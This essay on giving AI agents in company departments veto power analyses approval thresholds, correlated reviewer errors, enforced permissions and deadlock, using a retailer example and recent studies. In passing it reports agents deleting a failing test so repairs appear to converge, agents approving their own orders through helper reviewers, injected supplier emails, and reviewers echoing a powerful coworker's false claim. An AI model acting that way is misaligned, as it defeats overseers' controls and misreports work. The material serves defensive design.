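|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company's | 36,000 | 144,000 | 20% |
| Legal's | 1,800 | 144,000 | 1.2% |
| Purchasing's | 36,000 | 14,400 | 71% |

With a threshold of 1.2 percent, legal would refuse even an ordinary supplier with a 2 percent risk of non-delivery. The company can prevent this by having finance supply *B* and *H*, legal supply only *p*, and a program compare *p* with the threshold. Legal could still exaggerate *p*, but someone could check it against the evidence for it.

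### When a hold is better than a block

The threshold assumes that legal must decide now with what it knows. Suppose that it can instead hold the order for three days and check the supplier, at a cost of 3,000 euros in lost sales. The check flags 90 percent of suppliers that would fail to deliver, but also 10 percent of those that would deliver. If the company orders only from suppliers that pass, its average result in euros is

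0.9 × (1 − *p*) × 36,000 − 0.1 × *p* × 144,000 − 3,000 = 29,400 − 46,800*p*.

| Legal's first estimate | Approve now | Hold and check | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32,400 | 28,464 | 0 |
| 25% | −9,000 | 17,700 | 0 |
| 70% | −90,000 | −3,360 | 0 |

With these invented figures, a hold is the best choice for any estimate between about 5 and 63 percent. That range includes the retailer's order and many others that the simple threshold would block. The range shrinks as delay becomes more expensive or the check less accurate. If legal has nothing more to learn, a hold only adds delay, and if the supplier's offer expires tonight, a three-day hold has the same effect as a block.

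The case for blocking an action is also weaker when the action is easier to reverse. If the retailer could recover half the prepayment from a supplier that failed to deliver, *H* would fall to 72,000 euros and the threshold would rise to 33 percent. Koch likewise reserves checks before execution mainly for actions that are hard to undo and leaves the rest to later audits.

A company can also let work start without approval and keep the power to stop it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Stopping a project under way costs money, so the superior does it only when the stakes exceed that cost. The retailer could let purchasing place small orders with cancellation rights and have legal cancel one only if the expected loss exceeds the cancellation fee. This arrangement does not suit prepayments, because most of the possible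 loss occurs when the money is sent.

### Why an uninformed reviewer approves everything

Aghion and Tirole wrote their paper mainly to explain why people with the right to decide often have little control over what happens. They call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project to a superior, who may overrule it. The superior learns what the available projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, worth *V* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αV* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

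*EV* + (1 − *E*)*eαV*.

The second term covers the cases in which she knows nothing and accepts the subordinate's proposal, because it is worth something to her on average, while a project chosen blindly could be much worse. If *e* is 0.9 and *E* is 0.8, the subordinate's choice prevails in 18 percent of cases. If *E* falls to 0.1, that share rises to 81 percent, although the superior's formal rights are unchanged.

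A veto improves decisions only when its holder has information that puts some orders above the blocking threshold and others below it. If 2 percent of orders are harmful and legal has no information that distinguishes them, its estimate is 2 percent for every order. That is below the 20 percent threshold, so legal should approve them all, and the company would get the same results without the veto. If 30 percent were harmful, legal should block them all, including the sound ones.

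The superior in the model investigates less when she supervises more people or when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a subordinate with an unwelcome project might submit it late, since a rushed superior is less likely to overrule it. The retailer can remove the advantage of submitting late by giving legal a fixed review period that starts only when purchasing has submitted a complete order.

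In the model, companies have a reason to accept some overload among superiors, because employees put more effort into finding projects when they are rarely overruled. An AI purchasing agent is unlikely to bring the same benefit, because it does not become discouraged in the same way, although stored lessons about past refusals could make it propose less. A company therefore has less reason to leave a reviewing system short of time or information than to do the same to a human manager.

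A footnote in the paper describes an exception. If some proposals would harm the superior, she can refuse to approve any until the subordinate provides verifiable information that rules out the harmful ones. Legal could likewise reject every large prepayment unless it comes with a current company register entry and signed delivery terms. This works only for information that purchasing can obtain and legal can verify.

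### Which unit should hold a veto

The best reason to give a unit a veto is that it holds the decisive fact, as legal does here. But the company could instead have the payment software enforce a restriction based on that fact, without letting legal judge the rest of the order. A right to overrule can also make units share less information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the superior's has reason to withhold information that would help the superior investigate. A purchasing system set up to get orders through could share less with legal for the same reason.

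The order must also reach the unit that has the relevant fact. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, agents assigned contract reviews based on reviewers' bids and the abilities they claimed to have. In 149 of 240 runs, the review went to a reviewer without access to the necessary policy evidence. The retailer avoids this problem by sending every large prepayment to legal.

A unit may also be allowed to block an action because it would bear the harm. Finance has to find the money for wages if the prepayment empties the account, so it has good reason to examine the prepayment closely. But such a unit may ignore the benefits to everyone else, as legal did with its 1.2 percent threshold. The company could instead charge losses to purchasing's budget, so that purchasing weighs them before it proposes anything. This works only for losses the budget can cover.

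The threshold does not apply when a unit blocks an action because of a legal duty. A payment that breaks the law remains illegal however profitable the order is. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that contracts or the law should protect employees from orders to cover up a scandal or pollute a river. However, many duties are broad, and a unit could cite "treat suppliers fairly" in support of almost any refusal. The company can require the legal department's system to name the provision and send the case to the officer responsible for the duty, because software cannot hold that responsibility.

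Whichever ground applies, the unit under review should have no power over the reviewer. Ma et al. had agents review an incident that a coworker had falsely blamed on an outside vendor. The reviewers' official reports repeated the claim in 1.7 percent of runs when it came from an intern, but in 20 percent when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. The reviewers also opened fewer evidence records in the second case. A smaller test of 48 runs separated the effect of the title from that of the power. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points and the title did not, though a difference of this size could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Purchasing should therefore not control legal's budget, legal's performance score or the instructions for legal's system.

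### Verdicts with and without force

A reviewing system can also issue formal verdicts that pause work but cannot block it. *pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a system of this kind for developing economic theory. Agents build a model in stages, and nine "gate" agents each look for a particular fault, such as a gap in a proof. A gate returns PASS if it finds no such fault. If it returns REFRAME, the run pauses, and a researcher receives the reason, its severity and a recommended stage to return to. The researcher can accept the recommendation, override it with a recorded justification, edit the work or end the run.

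The designers chose this because each gate is a language model that may make the errors it looks for, and because economic theory has no test that can certify a finished model as correct. In their view, a gate that issued certificates would only hide its mistakes by making them appear verified.

Zhu and colleagues compared the gated system with a plain request to the same model on five tasks. Two evaluators, one an AI model, judged the results without knowing which was which and preferred the gated version in four tasks. Its faults had an average severity of 1.16 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.58 for the plain request. The largest gain came in a task that falsely described the American candy market as a monopoly. A gate rejected the premise and the researcher agreed, whereas the ungated version built its model on the mistake. In the task the gated version lost, its checks had flagged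 the relevant assumptions, but serious errors remained. The gated version also used 4.6 to 18 times as much computing and received more expert help, so the study cannot show how much the gates contributed.

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which software enforces the verdict on an AI's actions. An AI seller bargained with 50 simulated buyers who used tactics such as emotional manipulation and false urgency. The software checked each of the seller's actions and could approve, revise, block or escalate it. For example, if the seller offered 85 dollars when its minimum was 90, the software changed the offer to 90.

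| Control on the seller | Runs with a violation | Runs with a valid deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Enforced minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| Enforced rules that can only block (two versions) | 0% | 60–62% |
| Enforced rules that can also revise | 0% | 94% |

The zeros are partly expected, because the software enforces many of the limits that define a violation. The difference between the last two rows is more informative. Blocking alone lost about a third of the possible deals, and replacing a forbidden offer with the nearest permitted one recovered most of them. Such a replacement is easy to find for a price but harder to find for a supplier under inquiry. A buyer that worked out the minimum price could also insist on paying exactly that, which Shi and colleagues did not test.

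The retailer can make a veto binding where the rule is exact and software can read the facts, as with a minimum cash balance or a ban on prepaying suppliers under inquiry. But if the legal department's model only finds a worrying news report about a supplier, it should pause the order until a person has read the report.

### Enforcement in permissions and code

Writing "never pay without legal's approval" in the prompt of purchasing's system does not reliably let legal block a payment. In the bargaining test, a seller with written rules in its prompt broke them about as often as a seller without any. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and had them judge 150 cases five times each. They allowed 349 of 447 dangerous operations, or 78 percent. One model allowed all of them because it treated the request as permission, while the other two required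 confirmation even for legitimate deletions. When a model judged the same case repeatedly, its decisions agreed only 49 to 71 percent of the time.

The alternative is to enforce separation of duties, the accounting term for keeping proposal and approval apart. Jing divides the work between a planner that drafts an action, a gate that decides on it, an executor that checks the approval again before acting, and an auditor that reviews the records. In his tests, the attack success rate fell from 98.3 percent with direct execution to 7.7 percent. Much of the final drop, from 30.8 to 7.7 percent, came from a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach whatever the gate decides. The system also refused 11.1 percent of harmless tasks. Jing wrote the benchmark himself and excluded agents that work together to evade the controls.

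*L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, builds a similar separation into its permissions. An agent can pass permissions to agents it creates but can never grant any to itself. The design can also be set up so that the party that writes an action cannot run it, and so that each approval specifies the exact content approved. In the retailer's case, purchasing would write the order and a separate payment program would hold the bank credentials. The program would pay only if it found a valid approval from legal and finance for that version of the order. Purchasing's agent could not release the money even if a supplier's email persuaded it to try.

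The separation fails if agents can freely approve one another's requests, a danger Jing takes from an industry analysis. If purchasing could create a helper agent that counted as a reviewer, it could in effect approve its own order. The payment program should therefore accept approval only from the unit that holds the veto, and purchasing should not be able to issue or pass on legal's credentials.

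Agents that can check permissions may not do so. Ma and colleagues simulated specialist agents that could ask what a requester was allowed to see. In 90 runs, the agents never asked, and restricted information reached an unauthorised requester in 70. The researchers then changed the software so that each request included the requester's permissions, and no restricted information got out in 20 new runs. They tested this change with only one model.

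Companies may have to build such controls themselves. According to *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), three of four widely used agent frameworks have no built-in confinement, and the fourth has only part of it.

Code also enforces mistakes in the rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that deterministic systems need precise policies. A rule against "prepayments" could miss a "reservation fee" that carries the same risk, so the retailer should define the term as any payment before delivery. Even a well-written rule can fail in the software. By running test cases, Jing found four defects that design reviews had missed. One made the system stricter than intended, so it did not show up in the overall safety figures. Before relying on legal's veto, the retailer should therefore test it with both sound and forbidden orders and check that the sound ones go through.

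## How adding vetoes changes errors and costs

The 20 percent threshold applies to one veto over one order. The retailer also has to decide how many of its systems should be able to veto the same order. Adding vetoes reduces missed errors but increases wrongful blocks.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed this trade-off for organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared two extreme structures. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, so each reviewer holds a veto. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as when an inventor needs only one of several investors to agree.

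Suppose each reviewer passes a sound action with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.20, independently of the others. If any of three reviewers can veto an action, 0.95³ = 0.857 of the sound actions and 0.20³ = 0.008 of the bad ones pass. A majority vote passes more of both, but fewer than a rule that requires only one approval.

| Rule | Sound actions passed | Bad actions passed |
|---|---|---|
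| One reviewer | 95% | 20% |
| Three reviewers, each with a veto | 85.7% | 0.8% |
| Three reviewers, two approvals needed | 99.3% | 10.4% |
| Three reviewers, one approval needed | 99.99% | 48.8% |

The majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but only because all three reviewers in this example can detect the same faults. Systems in different departments often can't. If only legal has information about the inquiry, finance and the warehouse will pass the order as readily as a sound one. Three vetoes then let through 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20, or 18 percent, of such orders, barely less than the 20 percent that legal would miss alone. A majority vote would let through 92 percent.

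The three vetoes still block 14 percent of sound orders. Finance's veto is still useful against cash problems, and the warehouse's against lack of space, but neither adds much protection against a bad supplier. This is another reason to limit each veto to its department's area of expertise.

### How many vetoes are worth their cost

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz looked for the best number of reviewers, weighing the gains from more evaluation against its cost. The retailer can do a simple version of this calculation for reviewers that can all recognise the same fault. Let *π* be the share of orders that are harmful, *H* the loss from a harmful order and *B* the benefit of a sound one. The *n*th veto affects only the orders that the other *n* − 1 reviewers would pass, so it is worthwhile when

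*π* × 0.20ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.80 × *H* > (1 − *π*) × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.05 × *B*.

Each further veto shrinks the left side by 80 percent but the right side by only 5 percent. Soon few harmful orders remain to be stopped, while many sound ones can still be blocked.

This example has 1,000 orders like the retailer's, of which 20 are harmful. As before, a harmful order costs 144,000 euros and a sound one earns 36,000. The last column shows the result if purchasing can rescue every wrongly blocked order by revising it, at a cost of 3,000 euros in lost sales.

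| Vetoes | Harmful orders passed | Sound orders blocked | Total loss if blocks are final | Total loss if revision rescues sound orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | €2.88 million | €2.88 million |
| 1 | 4 | 49 | €2.34 million | €0.72 million |
| 2 | 0.8 | 96 | €3.56 million | €0.40 million |
| 3 | 0.16 | 140 | €5.05 million | €0.44 million |

If blocks are final, one veto is best and two are worse than none, but two are best if purchasing can revise blocked orders. A company that makes objections easier to resolve can therefore benefit from more reviewers. More vetoes are also more useful when harmful orders are more common. With 200 harmful orders in 1,000, two vetoes would be best even if blocks were final. These totals leave out the cost of running the reviewers.

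### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All these figures assume independent errors. Suppose instead that in 30 percent of cases the three reviewers share one verdict, and otherwise judge independently. The share of bad actions that gets past all three is then

0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.0656, or 6.6 percent.

That is about eight times the original 0.8 percent. The share of sound actions that pass rises from 85.7 to 88.5 percent, because the reviewers now tend to wrongly block the same orders.

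Measurements suggest that 30 percent is a realistic figure. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. They extend the work of Sah and Stiglitz by giving each reviewer a score

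*Z* = √*ρ* × *W* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ε*,

where *W* is the same for all reviewers of an item, *ε* is different for each reviewer, and *ρ* is the correlation between their scores. A reviewer approves if its score is below a cutoff, which determines how often it approves overall.

For openly available models from different families, Li and Hai estimate an average *ρ* of 0.60 on bad items and 0.58 on good ones. Under their formula, with these values and the pass rates of the three reviewers above, 6.4 percent of bad actions and 89 percent of sound ones would pass all three vetoes. Assuming a shared verdict in 30 percent of cases gives almost the same result.

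The averages leave out models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because their correlations cannot be estimated. The models gave their verdicts without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let 11 of the open models reason, the estimated correlation on bad items fell in all four tasks, by 0.13 to 0.36, though the fall in maths could be due to chance. They found no clear change among eight commercial models.

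Another way to measure overlap is to ask how many independent reviewers a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*).

Kohli measured *φ* = 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. By the same formula, three reviewers would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. Kohli's *φ* is the correlation between errors rather than underlying scores, so it is not directly comparable with Li and Hai's *ρ*.

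All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A judge counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous. But ambiguity does not explain the shared errors, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

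Unanimous approval is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates a panel whose members, if independent, would all be wrong about once in twenty million items. With a correlation of 0.5 between their underlying scores, they are all wrong about once in 66 items. Li and Hai describe cases in which approval by all nine members of a panel is weaker evidence than approval by eight, which can happen when reviewers' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

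Correlations between pairs of reviewers can also understate the risk that all the reviewers miss the same bad order. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 20 percent of bad orders, and that both reviewers in any pair miss 4 percent, as they would if their errors were independent. The share that all three miss could still be anywhere from zero, if each pair misses different orders, to 4 percent, if every pair misses the same ones.

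Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a group fails together. In his data, all 67 language models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to their average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1 percent. With only 17 such failures, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3.0 and 8.1 percent. A company that wants to know how often bad orders get past three reviewers with vetoes should therefore give all three the same set of known bad orders and count how many they all approve.

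### What mixing suppliers achieves

When Li and Hai asked one model about the same item several times, its scores had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers barely reduced the error. If a company uses one model in three departments, the three may therefore catch few more errors than one would wherever they all see the same information.

Buying from different suppliers gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60 percent on the smaller, compared with 13 and 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed only 6.6 and 2.2 percentage points more often, after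 adjusting for accuracy and, where known, other features of the models. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, so a company that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may get two reviewers with similar weaknesses.

Later studies also found that errors were only slightly less correlated between suppliers than within them. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different families. When he kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Chen found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixed set of tasks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Li and Hai found no clear difference after adjusting for capability and task. A different supplier is therefore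 weak evidence that two models err independently, and testing directly which faults both miss is more informative.

Panels of different models have also gained little from voting. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models from different suppliers and found that voting was 1.01 percentage points more accurate than single models. The expected gain would be about 9 points if the models' errors were independent. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

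Reviewers that use different methods may share fewer errors. *Theoria* (2026) compares a checker that examines an argument step by step with two judges that assess it as a whole. At least one of the three made an error on 15 problems, but all three made errors on only two of them, though the sample is small. Using a different type of software does not guarantee different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automated judge applying the same scoring rules.

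For the retailer, the safest source of variety is different evidence, such as a company register entry that does not depend on purchasing's note.

The rule for combining verdicts can matter more than a precise estimate of the overlap. Li and Hai used half of their test items to choose how many approvals to require, and the other half to measure the cost of errors. On their scale, the average cost was 60.25 with a simple majority. It fell to 52.50 when they based the number on the costs of the two kinds of error, and to 50.77 when they also allowed for correlation. About four fifths of the improvement came from taking costs into account.

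### When violations are rare

Even an accurate checker makes mostly wrongful blocks when almost everything it checks is sound. Let *v* be the share of actions that are violations, *c* the share of violations that the checker catches, and *w* the share of sound actions that it blocks. The share of its blocks that are right is

*vc* / (*vc* + (1 − *v*)*w*).

On its designers' benchmark, Distributed Sentinel caught about 96 percent of violations and blocked about 27 percent of sound actions. If a checker with those rates reviewed 1,000 actions, 20 of them violations, it would stop about 19 of the violations and block about 265 of the 980 sound actions. About 7 of every 100 blocks would be correct, compared with 93 on the benchmark, where most actions were violations.

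Catching more violations would hardly change the share of correct blocks, which would still be 7 percent if the checker caught all 20. If it blocked only 2 percent of sound actions, about half its blocks would be correct. A company that compares checkers only by the violations they catch will therefore overlook how often they block sound actions, which affects daily work most.

The checker's approvals are more informative than its blocks. About one in 900 of the actions it passes is a violation, compared with one in 50 before the check. But it wrongly blocks about 14 sound actions for every violation it stops, so it is worthwhile only if a violation costs more than 14 times as much as a wrongful block. A harmful order costs the retailer only four times the profit on a sound one, so the checker would lose money if its blocks were final. It could be well worth having if a wrongful block only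 delays an order briefly while another system looks at it.

The retailer could also block an action only when two checkers object. This is a polyarchy, because one approval is enough for the action to pass. Two independent checkers with the same error rates would stop about 18 of the 20 violations and block 71 sound actions instead of 265, so about one in five blocks would stop a real violation. But two copies of one model would often object to the same sound actions, so the improvement would be much smaller.

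### Team of Rivals

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on critics with vetoes in commercial use. The researchers work for Isotopes AI, which built the system they describe. It analyses financial data using more than 50 specialised agents. A planning agent sets out the steps and acceptance criteria, and the user approves the plan before work starts. Other agents then write and run the code.

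Three kinds of critic can veto the results. One checks the code, one checks charts, and the third, an output critic, checks whether the final result meets the user's request. A rejected draft goes back to the agents that produced it, and after repeated rejections the problem goes to the user. The critics run on models from different suppliers than the agents whose work they check.

In one session, the system had to match nine invoices with a company's recorded expenses. The code critic flagged that the software had failed to extract some invoice numbers, issue dates and totals. The agents needed four attempts to fix the invoice numbers and two each to fix the dates and totals. Without the critic, the result would have had the right format but empty fields. A fixed rule that rejects empty fields could also have caught these faults, probably at lower cost.

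Across 522 sessions with customers, critics sent back work in 392. The remaining 130 passed at the first attempt.

| Stage | Sessions entering | Sessions resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 522 | 130 | 24.9% |
| Code and chart critics | 392 | 344 | 87.8% |
| Output critic | 48 | 7 | 14.6% |
| Rejected by the user | 41 | – | – |

Users rejected 7.9 percent of all sessions. The code critic accounts for 337 of the 344 sessions resolved at its stage, and the chart critic for the other 7. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues estimate that another critic as effective as the output critic would save only six more sessions. They attribute the remaining rejections to ambiguous requests, matters of taste and unusual cases that need outside information.

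### Whether the critics caught real errors

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues count every intervention by a critic as an error in the work, which gives a base error rate of 75 percent. But some of the rejected drafts may have been good. If a critic sends back a good draft and later approves another one, the session counts as both an error and a successful recovery. A stricter critic could therefore improve the reported results even if the work were no better.

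The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure wrongful blocks, because nobody established whether each rejected draft was correct. They argue that the process corrects itself, since further attempts move towards approval. That would limit how many sound projects the system abandons, but the customer would still pay for the extra attempts. A wrongful objection can also damage good work. In a separate test, the researchers asked a single agent to verify five of its own correct answers, and it changed three to wrong ones.

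The 87.8 percent catch rate appears to be the share of sessions that needed no further correction after the code or chart critic intervened, not the share of faults that these critics detected, because the code critic's 385 interventions include all 48 sessions that went on to the output critic. Errors that neither the critics nor the user noticed count as successes, so the true error rate could be higher than 7.9 percent.

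A probability model in the paper seems to confirm the results. It multiplies the base error rate by the share of sessions that escaped each layer of critics and arrives at 7.8 percent, almost exactly the observed rate of user rejections. But all three factors come from the same sessions:

392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522.

The intermediate numbers cancel, so the model would match any data. The difference between 7.8 and 7.9 percent is due to rounding. The match is therefore not evidence that the layers make errors independently, an assumption the researchers describe as an approximation.

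The comparison with a single agent is more informative because it used the invoice reconciliation task, which had a known correct answer. The task contained a 40-dollar discrepancy, which a single agent found in 6 of 10 trials (60 percent). The agent sounded equally confident when it was wrong. The full system was correct in 18 of 20 trials (90 percent) but took 4.2 minutes on average, compared with one to two minutes for the single agent.

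With so few trials, the difference could still be luck. If both systems were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the team's favour would occur about 8 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The trials also all repeated one task. The single agent was not given as much computing for extra attempts, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the critics from that of more computing.

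### What the retries cost

In the 392 retried sessions, work after the first attempt used 38.6 percent of the credits that customers paid for and 21.8 percent of the active time. The shares differ because language model calls make up most of the cost, while running the code is fast.

| Extra attempts | Sessions | Share of credits spent on retries | Share of time spent on retries |
|---|---|---|---|
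| 1–2 | 157 | 19.6% | 10.0% |
| 3–5 | 126 | 31.8% | 21.6% |
| 6 or more | 109 | 48.1% | 27.4% |
| All retried sessions | 392 | 38.6% | 21.8% |

The retries used 7,842 credits on top of 12,484 for the first attempts, an increase of 63 percent. The 38.6 percent that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe as overhead is the retries' share of total credits. The 63 percent increase still understates the cost of the critics, because their review of every first draft is counted in the first attempt.

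Sessions with six or more extra attempts made up 28 percent of retried sessions but used 68 percent of the credits spent on retries. Limiting attempts would therefore save the most in these sessions, but the paper does not report how many of them ended in work the user accepted. The company would need that figure to decide whether a seventh attempt is worth paying for.

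## Deadlock, escalation and override

A limit on attempts ends a revision loop but leaves the order undecided. The retailer's order can get stuck in three ways.

In a deadlock, each system waits for another. Suppose finance reserves cash for an order only after the warehouse has booked a slot, the warehouse books only after legal has cleared the supplier, and legal starts its check only after finance has reserved the cash. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they block the order indefinitely.

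In an endless revision, the systems keep changing a proposal without reaching agreement. For example, the purchasing system changes the payment date, then the quantity, then the date again, and another system objects to each version.

In an impasse, no possible purchase order meets everyone's limits. For example, finance can pay only 96,000 euros in advance, the supplier accepts that sum only if it can deliver everything at once, and the warehouse has room for the goods only if they arrive in two deliveries. Better communication can resolve a deadlock, but an impasse lasts until someone changes a limit or overrides a veto.

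### Agents that wait for one another

Computer scientists illustrate deadlock with the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in the 1960s. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at once, everyone holds one fork and waits forever for the other. Departments can deadlock in the same way if purchasing has reserved the last spare cash for an order and is waiting for a warehouse slot, while marketing has reserved that slot for a campaign and is waiting for the cash.

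In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the dining philosophers. At each step, an agent could grab a fork, release its forks or wait. The instructions told the agents to avoid deadlock but not how. A run also counted as a deadlock if it reached 30 steps before everyone had eaten enough. Each model played 20 or 30 runs per condition.

| Agent | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when agents take turns | Meals per 100 steps when all act at once |
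|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13% | 0% | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 15 |

Choosing at random led to fewer deadlocks than using any of the models, probably because identical models tend to reach for the same side at the same moment. But three of the models served more meals than random choice did, so a low deadlock rate does not by itself mean that work gets done. Taking turns eliminated deadlocks for most agents, but not for Claude Opus 4.5, which kept waiting until time ran out.

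The researchers then varied the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One round of messages before each step barely helped, with deadlocks in 87 percent of runs. None of the 20 runs with three rounds deadlocked, but they needed four to five times as many model calls. A fixed order, in which even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, also eliminated deadlocks without any messages. It produced the most meals of any condition with five philosophers, but of the variants that largely avoided deadlock, it shared meals least evenly. Letting agents remember earlier steps made no detectable difference.

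Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they tested most of the changes on one model, and deadlock rates ranged from 25 to 90 percent across models under identical rules. The fixed order is still easy to adopt. If the retailer's software makes every project reserve cash before space, the marketing campaign cannot hold a slot while it waits for money.

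The same researchers tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026). With five philosophers and five rounds of turns, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 percent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because the runs were shorter and timeouts did not count as deadlocks. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17 percent of runs, but none of its philosophers ever ate. It still scored 0.83 on average, close to Opus's 0.87, because the scoring gave a full point for avoiding deadlock. A retailer that measures its systems only by how rarely orders stall could make the same mistake, so it should also count completed orders.

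### Revision without agreement

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that groups of agents often failed to settle on a number even though no agent preferred one number to another. Agreement was unreliable even without hostile agents, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions rather than agreement on a corrupted value. In *DPBench*, by contrast, doubling the number of philosophers to ten cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90 to 10 percent. One philosopher who gets both forks is enough to break a deadlock, whereas agreement needs every agent. An order that every reviewer must approve is more like the agreement task.

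*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a majority for one answer may not last, because the agents can keep refining their answers. The retailer can prevent this by freezing a version of the order once reviewers start to approve it.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes how much work an unproductive loop can consume. Agents tried to repair automated software tests, and 3 of 10 groups of scenarios never converged. One group produced 113 failure reports in a row, each after the maximum of 16 retries, for a total of about 1,800 retries without a single runnable test. The limit applied to each cycle, but new cycles kept starting. Another scenario appeared to converge only after the test case that kept failing was deleted. The retailer should check that no order passed because someone dropped the requirement it had failed.

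Some agent software sets no limit on retries, tool calls or conversation turns, so it could loop indefinitely. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that flagged 74 potential infinite loops. Missing limits accounted for 47 of these, including one in a sample assistant published by NVIDIA. The scan examined code, so it does not show how often such loops occur in use.

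*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several independent stopping rules: a cap of typically 20 to 50 steps, a limit on time or money, and a test for lack of progress, such as three identical outputs or a repeated error message. When any rule triggers, the loop saves its state and passes the case to a person or a higher-level orchestrator. For the retailer's order, two successive refusals with the same reason code would be good evidence that a third revision will not help.

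### When no change can satisfy every veto

In political science, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo.

Suppose three of the retailer's units each have a veto over how many weeks of stock to hold. Finance's favourite level is 2 weeks, the warehouse's is 5 and purchasing's is 9, and each unit prefers levels closer to its favourite. If the present level is *q*, a unit whose favourite is *i* accepts any level between *q* and 2*i* − *q*.

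| Unit and its favourite | Accepts if the present level is 6 | Accepts if the present level is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, 2 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 12 |
| Warehouse, 5 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 12 |
| Purchasing, 9 | 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 |
| All three | No change | 6 to 12 |

At 6 weeks, finance and the warehouse veto any increase and purchasing vetoes any reduction. At 12 weeks, all three would approve any level between 6 and 12. The units can therefore move to 7 weeks from 12, but not from 6.

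No change can pass from any level between 2 and 9. Removing the warehouse's veto would not help, because the warehouse is between finance and purchasing, and any change they both prefer also suits it. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". A company that wants quicker decisions therefore gains more by bringing the preferences of the two extreme units closer together than by removing vetoes in the middle.

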